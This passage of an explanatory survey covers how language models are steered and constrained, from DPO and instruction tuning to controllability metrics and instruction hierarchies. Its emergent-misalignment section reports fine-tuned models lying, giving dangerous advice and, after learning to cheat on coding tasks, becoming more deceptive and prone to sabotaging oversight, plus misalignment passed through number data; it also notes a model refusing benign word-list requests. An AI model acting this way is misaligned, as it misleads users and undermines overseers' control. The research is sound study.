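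One copy of the model can serve many tasks because an operator can switch prefixes between requests. But nobody can edit a prefix by hand as they would a written prompt.

Prefixes also lose influence as the text gets longer. *LaPA²* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces this to attention. If a head attended equally to all positions, a ten-vector prefix would get 10 percent of the head's attention at position 100 and 2 percent at position 500. In tests with learned topic prefixes, the second half of the text scored 86 percent for topic relevance in 256-token texts and 75 percent in 512-token texts. Instructions in ordinary words lost influence in much the same way. Raising the prefix's attention scores as the text grows reduces the loss without further training.

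### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a model on requests in ordinary language. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, rewrote more than 60 existing data sets as instructions with answers and fine-tuned a 137-billion-weight model on them. They then tested it on types of task left out of the training. It beat zero-shot GPT-3, a larger model, on 20 of 25 data sets, and on six it also beat GPT-3 with demonstrations in the prompt. The model had evidently learned to carry out requests in general, beyond the tasks it was trained on.

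Once a model is trained, a user can ask for anything words can express and change it with every request, but how reliably the model complies still depends on the training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, used people's comparisons between outputs as well as example answers for training. The resulting models followed explicit constraints in an instruction more reliably than GPT-3 did.

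### Preference training and the DPO loss

Comparisons are often easier to collect than good example answers. In the usual procedure, a fine-tuned model writes two answers to a prompt and a person picks the better one, $y_w$, over the other, $y_l$. Developers fit a reward model *r* to many such choices, on the assumption that

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

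Reinforcement learning then changes the language model's weights to raise the reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model. This requires several models and a lot of sampling during training.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, known as DPO. It starts from the best policy for this objective, $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

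$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

*Z* is very expensive to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. Putting the difference into the formula for people's choices, and replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi$, gives a loss that needs no reward model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

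Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.08. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is $-\log\tfrac12 = 0.693$. Some training later, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.04. With $\beta = 0.5$,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(0.5\log 2 - 0.5\log\tfrac12\big) = -\log\sigma(0.693) = -\log\tfrac23 = 0.405$$

The loss has dropped even though the rejected answer is still twice as probable as the preferred one, because the loss depends only on how much each answer's probability has changed relative to the reference model. The loss would also be 0.405 if the preferred answer's probability had fallen to 0.005 and the rejected answer's to 0.01. A falling loss therefore does not prove that the model gives the preferred answer more often.

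If two thirds of people prefer the first answer, the average loss for this pair is lowest at this point. If everyone prefers it, the loss keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero. A weight on each update shrinks as the model gets the pair right, here from 0.25 before training to 0.17. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

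In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than reinforcement learning did and matched or beat it in summarization and dialogue. In both methods, the developer chooses the comparisons and $\beta$ before training, and a user can change only the prompt afterwards.

### Paying once or paying for every answer

Preference training and reward-guided decoding have the same optimum, $\pi^*$. A decoder with an exact value function would sample from it, as would a network that perfectly minimised the training objective. In practice, the two make different errors because a decoder depends on its estimate of the value of a partial answer, while a trained network has to generalise from the prompts in its training data.

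Training also differs from guided decoding in that most of its extra compute is used up front rather than on each answer. If training takes as much compute as a million ordinary answers, and guided decoding triples the compute for each answer, training uses less in total after 500,000 answers. But training fixes the trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model, so a developer who wants a different $\beta$ has to train again. With guided decoding, the developer can change $\beta$ for the next request.

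*C³TG* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lets a user set weights for attributes such as joy, humour and formality for each text. The system combines the predictions of a separate fine-tuned model for each attribute, scores the result with classifiers, and has a language model rewrite it in up to three stages. This decoding method still relies on training, because the attribute models have to be fine-tuned first.

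### What the objective leaves open

Preference training maximises the average reward over its training prompts, so it can favour a model that fails badly on a few of them. For example, a model that earns a reward of 1 on 99 prompts out of 100 and −5 on the last averages 0.94, and training would favour it over a model that earns 0.9 on every prompt. The objective does not constrain the model's responses to prompts outside the training data.

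The reward is also a stand-in for what people want. In a board game, a program can check who won. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that text generation has no such built-in reward, so developers have to construct one from human data. DPO has no separate reward model, but it fits the same human choices, including any mistakes in them.

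### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one task can also change its answers on unrelated subjects, because all its answers depend on the same weights. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a case they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. On questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice.

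*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the study's two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. Neither caused broad misalignment in the original tests. The researchers suggested that the flawed code mattered because it implied bad intentions.

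Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment in four models. GPT-4o scored the answers to eight open questions from 0 to 100, where higher is better:

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

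Training on secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so part of their decline comes from fine-tuning itself. None of the four models lost a detectable amount of general knowledge after training on insecure code.

Training data doesn't have to contain code to cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on data sets of 6,000 wrong answers, each covering one field, such as health, law or car maintenance. All of these data sets caused more misalignment than insecure code did, and subtle errors did slightly more harm than absurd ones. Rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. Because a score carries far less information than an example answer, they concluded that broad misalignment must be easy to specify. Models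 that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but they did not become broadly misaligned.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the measurement. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour on prompts outside the training subject. Their score is the rise in misbehaviour as a share of the largest possible rise, so an increase from 20 to 60 percent counts as 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Both extremes need some caution, because Ministral also lost 6.7 points of general ability, and the researchers trained only small added matrices, which in Qwen3.8 covered the attention components of only 16 of its 64 layers.

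In this study, models trained on insecure code scored an average of 0.00 on the usual eight questions, though the training did increase discriminatory answers. Domingues and colleagues tested smaller models and counted only answers that scored below 30, which may explain the apparent contradiction with the table above. An average can fall a long way before many answers score below 30.

### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

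Dubiński and colleagues tested whether harmless data prevents misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90 percent insecure code, at most 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1 percent of GPT-4.1's were misaligned on the standard questions. When the researchers added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data, the rates rose to 25.0 and 43.3 percent. With the same instruction and only 20 percent insecure code, they were still 22.3 and 31.2 percent.

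The same test weakens the evidence from the control in which users requested insecure code for a legitimate reason. GPT-4.1 models trained on those requests gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when the question mentioned preparing a class, but almost never otherwise. In GPT-4o the rate was 0.3 percent. Including a legitimate reason therefore made misaligned answers less frequent but did not always eliminate them.

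Training on harmless data afterwards worked better than mixing it in. After 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 0.41 percent of questions with the coding instruction, about ten times the rate without it. Wang and colleagues had needed only 200 harmless examples to suppress misalignment on their own questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to doubt such quick recoveries. In its experiments, most of the apparent immediate recovery after a few good examples came from a difference in answer length. Once the lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

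### Competing explanations

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to a persona, a type of character that the model learned to imitate in pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate directions, to find which directions fine-tuning had strengthened in GPT-4o. One direction, which they call the "toxic persona", stood out. Adding it to the original model's activations caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from those of the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation would be.

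In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues argue that ordinary generalisation is enough to explain emergent misalignment. They measured how far each test prompt lay from the training data in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Single prompts are less predictable than this figure suggests, because it comes from groups of up to 20 prompts and from the best layer in each case. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict scores after it.

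Similarity explains the effect of the cues in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments well, since a coding instruction makes a question more like the training data. It also fits another of Li and colleagues' findings, that changing only the format of the training data, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average.

Li and colleagues also dispute that there is one general direction for misalignment. In an Olmo model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (cosine −0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. Prompting a model to play an evil character produced no link between harm and distance. These results count against the idea that misalignment is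 always a change to the same evil persona, but they do not rule out that fine-tuning strengthens such a persona in some models, mostly on prompts close to the training data.

Costa and Vicente propose that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. They had models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 19 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 73 percent of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code. Fine-tuning on secure code raised the figure to 48 percent, so much of the change occurs even with harmless training.

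In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers, removed any with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could become misaligned too, although its training data contained only numbers. Neither similarity nor bad advice can easily explain this result.

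## Measuring whether a model can be steered where asked

Prompts, decoding rules, steering vectors and training can all make a wanted attribute more likely, but that isn't enough for a user who asks for a slightly more formal letter. Some permitted prompt must be able to produce that degree of formality, the model must produce it when asked, and the rest of the letter should stay the same. A model can meet one of these requirements and fail the others, so researchers have begun to measure them separately.

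Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, compared what a model can produce with what people can get it to produce. They generated images with ten text-to-image models and gave people five attempts to reproduce each image with the model that had made it. Although every target was possible, other people rated 60 percent of the reproductions unsatisfactory. Practice helped little, as the fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first in 62 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. A smaller study with language models had similar results.

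### Reachable and controllable sets

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, a toolkit from Apple, take their definitions from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems such as aircraft. A conversation begins from a starting context $x_0$, such as an opening message. The user sends inputs $u_0, \dots, u_{t-1}$ from a permitted set $\mathcal{U}$, and a scorer turns the model's latest answer into a value $y_t$, such as its length or formality. The reachable set contains every value that some sequence of permitted inputs can produce:

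$$\mathcal{R}(x_0, \mathcal{U}, t) = \{\, y : \text{some } u_0, \dots, u_{t-1} \in \mathcal{U} \text{ give } y_t = y \,\}$$

This set is defined for a single starting context. A model is controllable on a range of values if it can reach all of them from every context. A single context from which it can't reach some value fails that test, so Cheng and colleagues also define a looser version, the $\alpha$-controllable set, which contains the values the model can reach from at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of contexts.

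Suppose there are four possible opening messages, and the user then asks for a sentence of 1 to 10 words. If the model can reach lengths of 2, 3, 5 and 8 from three of the four openings, and the remaining lengths from fewer than three, the controllable set for $\alpha = 0.25$ is {2, 3, 5, 8}.

### How many conversations an estimate needs

Nobody can calculate these sets from a model's weights, so Cheng and colleagues estimate them by sampling. They divide the scores into *N* bins, hold *m* conversations with randomly chosen inputs, and record which bins the answers fall into. They ignore any bin that random inputs hit with probability below *p*.

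For each remaining bin, the chance that all *m* conversations miss it is at most $(1-p)^m$. The chance of missing at least one of the *N* bins is therefore at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep this below a chosen failure probability $\delta$, the method needs

$$m \ge \max\left(N,\; \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

With 10 bins, a minimum probability of 5 percent and a 5 percent chance of failure, the fraction is log 0.005 / log 0.95, or about 103.3, so 104 conversations are enough. Cheng and colleagues tested this case by running the procedure 200 times on Gemma3-4B, a small Google model. The estimates met the promised 95 percent confidence, and about 40 conversations would have been enough.

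To estimate the controllable set, they repeat the procedure from *k* random contexts and keep the bins that the model reached from all of them. The number of contexts must satisfy

$$k \ge \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the error from bins that do not belong in the set and $\delta_C$ is the chance of exceeding that limit. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta_C = 0.025$, this requires 64 contexts. For an overall confidence of 95 percent, all 64 reachable-set estimates must be right at once, which raises the number of conversations per context from 104 to 198. The total is about 12,700.

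The rule for keeping bins is stricter than the definition of the 0.1-controllable set. A bin that the model can reach from 95 percent of contexts belongs in that set, but it has only about a 4 percent chance of being kept after 64 contexts. Cheng and colleagues state that their estimate includes every bin that belongs, which is wrong in such cases. So a bin's absence from the estimate is weaker evidence about its controllability than its presence is.

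### The formality experiment

Cheng and colleagues asked three small models for short stories with a randomly chosen formality between 0 and 1. A separate neural network scored each story. If the score missed the target, a fixed message gave the model the requested and actual scores. Each conversation had up to five turns.

In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) found that none of the three models was fully controllable without demonstrations. Gemma3-4B's estimated controllable set covered barely half the range after five turns. With five demonstrations in the first request, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B covered the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not.

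Feedback did not always bring the score closer to the target. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for a formality of 25.65 percent, it scored 12.27 at first and 25.24 after one correction. When they asked for 96.31 percent, it scored 99.72 at first and was still above 99.6 after three corrections. The model kept writing variations on "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once."

Cheng and colleagues also compared Qwen models of different sizes without demonstrations. Larger models covered more of the range, but even the one with 14 billion weights missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. The researchers compare this with 0.33, the average error of a model that picks its formality at random. The large model did respond to the requests, but its average error was no lower than that of a model that ignored them and always wrote at 0.5. Qwen3-4B did much better with five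 demonstrations and five turns, with a median error of 0.09.

A model can have a wide reachable set and still not follow requests. For example, a model that reversed every request for formal or casual text could still reach every level of formality. Two image models in the same study could produce every level of colour saturation, but the level they produced had a correlation below 0.1 with the level requested.

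Success on one task also did not predict success on another. With five demonstrations, Qwen3-4B could produce both odd and even numbers from every sampled context. Gemma3-4B could not, although it was the most controllable of the three at writing strings of a given length.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds only for the inputs, starting contexts and scorer that the researchers chose, and Cheng and colleagues say that their guarantees do not transfer to new choices. The proof works for any distribution of prompts, but the estimated set can change when the prompts change. Amo Alonso and Pavone's description of such certificates as independent of any particular prompt distribution is therefore true only of the proof. In the formality experiment, Cheng and colleagues had checked by hand that the extreme values were attainable, so a gap in the set means that their standard requests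 rarely led there, though a better prompt might.

The method of control also matters, because a target that is easy to reach with a prompt can be almost impossible to reach with a simple steering vector. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested targets at three levels of detail. In one example, the model had to express autonomy, then express it through self-directed choices, and finally use the word "self-authored". The score runs from 0 to 4 and combines success on the target with fluency and relevance. For personality targets in Gemma-2-9B, a steering vector made from a difference of averages scored 3.10 at the broadest level and 0.05 at the most specific. Instructions in the prompt scored 2.99 and 3.17 at the same two levels.

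Sampling also requires many more conversations when a user cares about several attributes. Four attributes with 10 bins each give 10,000 combinations. If all of them were equally likely, the formula would require about 122,000 conversations from each context. Cheng and colleagues note that real attributes tend to vary together, which reduces the number of combinations, but they describe the problem as open.

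### Miscalibration and side effects

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) represents each text as a point in a goal space, with one dimension per attribute, each scaled from 0 to 1. It measures how far a rewritten text is from the target, without trying to map every point the model can reach.

With two attributes, the goal space is a square, here with reading difficulty on the horizontal axis and formality on the vertical axis. An arrow from the original text to the target represents the requested change. The model is miscalibrated if the rewrite lands too far along the arrow or not far enough, and the rewrite has a side effect if it lands to one side of the arrow.

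Let $z_0$ be the original text, $z^*$ the target and $\hat z$ the rewrite. The steering error is the distance $\|z^* - \hat z\|$. Chang and colleagues split the difference $z^* - \hat z$ into a part $e_{\parallel}$ along the arrow and a part $e_{\perp}$ at right angles to it, and define

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\|e_{\parallel}\|}{\|z^* - z_0\|}, \qquad \text{side effect} = \frac{\|e_{\perp}\|}{\|\hat z - z_0\|}$$

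Miscalibration is a share of the change requested, and the side effect is a share of the change that the model made. Suppose the original text is at (0.2, 0.4) and the user wants it harder to read but equally formal, at (0.6, 0.4):

| Rewrite | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.7) | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.4), unchanged | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |

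The first rewrite is nearly difficult enough but much too formal, while the second has the right formality but is too difficult. Copying the original avoids side effects completely, so a low side-effect score means little unless miscalibration is also low.

The side-effect score can be misleading when a user asks for several changes. Suppose the user wants difficulty and formality each to rise by 0.3, and the model raises difficulty by 0.6 and leaves formality alone. The formulas give a miscalibration of 0 and a side effect of 0.71, even though the model changed no attribute the user wanted to keep the same. The score therefore includes uneven progress on the requested attributes as well as unrequested changes.

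### Results on 2,048 goals

Chang and colleagues used four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They took 64 texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television summaries, and set 32 goals for each text, which gave 2,048 requests. Each goal was to change three of the attributes by 0.1 to 0.7. The prompts described these amounts in words, with "slightly" for a change below 0.2 and "much" for one above 0.5. Before scoring, the researchers grouped the requested and actual changes into the same ranges so that models weren't penalised for the vagueness of these words.

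Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452 and GPT-4.1 had one of 0.429, compared with 0.770 for choosing a random level of each attribute. Larger models were better calibrated, with a median miscalibration of 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

Side effects improved much less. The best median score, from Llama-3.3-70B, was 0.718. A rewrite with that score strays about 46 degrees from the requested direction, so it moves slightly farther sideways than forwards. Every request named three attributes, so some of this sideways movement must come from uneven progress on them.

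A test with only reading difficulty and formality gives clearer evidence of unrequested change. When a prompt asked Llama-3.3-70B for harder text and did not mention formality, the text tended to become more formal too. The model's median steering error was also higher when a request moved the two attributes in opposite directions (0.535) than when it moved both the same way (0.404). Difficult texts are often formal, and the model seems to have trouble separating the two.

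Interactions between attributes can also be asymmetrical. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), which covers 67 behaviours in three open models, found cases where steering toward one behaviour amplified a second, but steering toward the second suppressed the first.

### Prompt wording, repeated attempts and training

Better prompts mainly improved calibration. The standard prompt included an instruction not to change anything else. When Chang and colleagues replaced that sentence with specific editing advice, the median miscalibration of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.667 to 0.444. Side effects remained severe with every wording they tried.

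Best-of-N sampling worked better. The best of four rewrites by Llama-3.1-8B had a median steering error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's with a single attempt. But doubling the number of attempts never reduced the median by more than 0.031, so the median was still at least about 0.25 with 128 attempts. The researchers also chose the best rewrite by measuring each one's distance from the target. An ordinary user could do this only by expressing the request as numbers and scoring every attempt. Still, the result shows that the model can produce better rewrites than it usually does. Similarly, people in Vafa and colleagues' study failed to recover images that the models could make.

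Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to make good rewrites more common. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on a simpler task, with only reading difficulty and formality and one requested change at a time, and rewarded it for a low steering error. The table shows averages for 1,024 requests about new texts:

| Method | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
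| Best of 128, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training cut the steering error by 60 percent, mostly by improving calibration. The untrained model had a low side-effect score partly because it changed the text so little. Its miscalibration was close to 1, the value for an unchanged text, and it copied the original word for word in 135 cases. After training, it never copied the original, and its side-effect score rose slightly. Training on only one kind of error made the other kind worse.

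Chang and colleagues also report that training helped the model control the two attributes independently, even though it was trained on only one change at a time. Before training, the average side-effect score was 0.216 when a request moved both attributes the same way and 0.330 when it moved them in opposite directions. Afterwards the scores were 0.322 and 0.317. Almost all of the narrowing came from worse scores on the easier, same-direction requests, so this is weak evidence of independent control.

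### Are the text measures fair?

Fixed formulas measure all four attributes. Reading difficulty, for instance, is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the US school grade needed to understand a text:

$$0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles raise the formality score, while pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections lower it. Chang and colleagues chose such formulas because anyone can check them and they always give the same result for the same text. If a neural network did the scoring, its mistakes would be hard to distinguish from those of the model under test.

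The formulas can still report a side effect that a reader would not notice. When asked to make a news story about a singer much more informal, the trained model wrote a chatty version in which the singer is "totally getting roasted". The average sentence grew from 23 to 33 words, which added 3.9 grades to the formula's score, while shorter words took off about 1.2. The formula therefore rated the text as nearly three grades harder, although the long sentences were largely filler such as "like" and "you know".

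To check the formulas, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B judge which of two versions had more of each attribute. It agreed with the formulas on 84 percent of pairs for length, 73 percent for reading difficulty and for formality, and 67 percent for variety of vocabulary, where guessing would give about 50 percent. The judge made mistakes, since it disagreed with a simple word count on 16 percent of pairs, so its judgments are only weak evidence for or against the other formulas. Ratings by human readers would be a better test.

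The choice of goals could also make models look worse. Chang and colleagues spread the goals evenly, so unusual requests such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as common ones. They assumed every goal was achievable but did not establish this for each text. In Vafa and colleagues' study, every target was known to be achievable because it came from the model itself.

These objections affect the exact size of the errors more than the overall conclusion. Length is a word count, and the models' difficulty with opposite changes is measurable because the formulas for formality and reading difficulty use different features of the text. For example, a writer can raise formality with more nouns and lower reading difficulty with shorter sentences.

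### Newer models

Chang and colleagues tested models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, along with open models of the same period. The language models in GenCtrl had at most 14 billion weights. The models of late 2026 are far more capable, so their errors are probably smaller than the figures above.

Partial evidence from newer models suggests that how closely a model meets a requested target depends heavily on the attribute. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) asked gpt-5-mini, grok-4.1-fast and gemini-3-flash for passages of a given length and reading level. The passages missed the requested length by 7 to 12 percent on average, but only 21 to 32 percent were at the requested reading level. At the two easiest levels the passages were about 2 to 3 school grades too easy, and at the two hardest they were 9 to 12 grades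 too hard. All three models erred in the same direction at each level, so a program could measure a passage and tell the model which way to revise it.

Even length is harder to control in long texts. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) found that as their output grew longer, three small open models got worse at estimating its length and missed requested lengths by more. Stronger models also differ in how they respond to a limit. In *MA-Bench* (2026), which tests operational planning, GPT-6 Astra typically wrote about 2,300 words with a word cap and 7,100 without one, while Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote about 5,200 with a cap. None of these newer results measures side effects, so they don't show whether the latest models can change one attribute without changing others.

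## Why steering a model is not the same as constraining it

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a policy on bereavement fares that its customer-service chatbot had misstated, a case that Amo Alonso and Pavone cite. The airline needed a chatbot that never misstates the policy, and one that is usually right doesn't meet that need. Such a requirement is a behavioural constraint, which must hold for every output in a stated range of situations. If *S* is that range, the constraint is

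$$p(y \mid x) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in S \text{ and every } y \text{ that breaks the requirement}$$

Steering usually aims to raise the average rate of compliance, which is a weaker goal than making every reply comply. Suppose chatbot A misstates the policy in 1 percent of its replies to each question, while chatbot B always misstates it on 1 percent of questions and never on the rest. Both comply 99 percent of the time, and neither meets the constraint. But B's operator could find the questions B gets wrong and send them to a person, and B would then meet the constraint on the remaining questions. This would not help A, because A can get any question wrong.

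### What a failure rate implies

If each reply independently fails to comply with probability *f*, the probability that all *n* replies comply is $(1-f)^n$. At a failure rate of 1 percent, the probability that 100 replies all comply is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent.

Passing every test can only put an upper limit on a model's failure rate. A model that fails 1 percent of the time would pass 300 tests in a row about 5 percent of the time, so 300 tests without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is below about 1 percent. In general, *n* tests without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/*n* at the same confidence level.

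| Failure rate | 100 replies all comply | 10,000 replies all comply | Clean tests needed to show a rate this low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | almost never | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | less than 0.01% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 37% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99% | 3,000,000 |

Independence matters when situations repeat. If 100 customers each ask one random question, both chatbots have a 37 percent chance of making no mistake. If one customer asks the same random question 100 times, A's chance is still 37 percent, but B's is 99 percent, because B is either always right or always wrong on a given question. The limit from testing applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the tests, so a thousand clean tests on short questions provide little evidence about long conversations.

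### Many instructions at once

The same multiplication applies within a single reply that has to satisfy several requirements. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between 1 and 12 instructions per prompt, such as avoiding a letter, writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain words. A program checked every instruction. With *k* instructions, the models followed each one at an average rate of about

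$$0.72 \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

When given eight instructions, the models followed each one about 41 percent of the time but followed all eight in only 5.7 percent of replies. The best model, GPT-5.5, followed every instruction in less than half of its replies once it was given seven, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer.

Vasileva found that failures on different instructions were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067. Yet if they were fully independent, an average success rate of 41 percent per instruction would mean that less than 0.1 percent of replies followed all eight, far below the actual 5.7 percent. Much of the gap probably comes from averaging over models. If one model follows each instruction 70 percent of the time and another 10 percent, their average is 40 percent, but the first follows all eight in 5.8 percent of replies. The scoring method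 may also have lowered some scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro put its answer between the required markers only 47 percent of the time, and when the markers were missing, the program scored the whole response.

If failures are independent, a model must follow each of eight instructions 99.87 percent of the time to follow all eight 99 percent of the time. Planning before writing did not help, and allowing five attempts or a round of self-correction added only one or two instructions before performance collapsed.

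Models have done much better on a different test. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a business report containing up to 500 given words. The best model included 68 percent of the words when given all 500. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a rerun in May 2026, in which GPT-5.5 included about 99 percent of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the words at 5,000 and refused some requests.

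GPT-5.5 can therefore include thousands of words on request and still fail on seven mixed instructions. A required word needs to appear only once, while a limit on sentence length applies to every sentence. Vasileva found that compliance fell fastest for instructions that the model has to track throughout the text. Even the 99 percent score leaves out about 50 words from a list of 5,000, so the report would still break a rule that every word must appear.

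### Unfamiliar instructions

Models can also do well on the kinds of instruction that developers train for and badly on others. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a set of 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models scored below 50 percent on it, although even models with 2 billion weights could score above 80 percent on IFEval, an older and widely used test.

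Scores have since risen. In November 2026, Grok 4.3 had the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, at 83.3 percent. But general ability does not guarantee a high score. In May, Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, reported 75.9 percent for GPT-5.5 but only 54.3 to 58.6 percent for the leading Claude models, one of which ranked near the top of a broader index of ability.

Training a model on checkable constraints helps it follow them, but can make the rest of its answer worse. Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model whenever a program confirmed that it had followed the constraints. Its score on IFBench, a test of constraint following, rose from 25.5 to 44.6 percent, while its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Models trained this way tended to prioritize the constraint over the task, so a model asked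 for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word might follow that rule but give a bad recipe.

### Conflicting instructions and long conversations

A company that builds a product on a language model usually gives it a system message, which contains standing instructions that should take precedence over what users type. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using simple conflicts such as a system message that required at least ten sentences and a user who asked for fewer than five. Six models followed such instructions 74.8 to 90.8 percent of the time when there was no conflict, but in a conflict they followed the system message only 9.6 to 45.8 percent of the time on average. GPT-4o did slightly worse than the smaller GPT-4o mini. Stating that the system instruction must always apply raised GPT-4o's rate on simple prompts from 47.0 to 63.8 percent.

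Later models do considerably better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, which upheld the system message against a conflicting user request 84.6 percent of the time on average. GPT-5.4 reached 98.3 percent. The two studies used different conflicts, so the difference between their results is only a rough measure of progress.

The average also hides how much compliance with the system message depends on which rule the company writes and how it words it. Models kept to permitted topics and opinions in 93.8 percent of cases but obeyed a ban on all use of tools, such as search or email, in only 53.2 percent. Adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised average compliance from 78.3 to 93.2 percent. A third version also prescribed the exact refusal. Average compliance with that version was 85.0 percent, but a reply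 then had to meet two requirements to pass.

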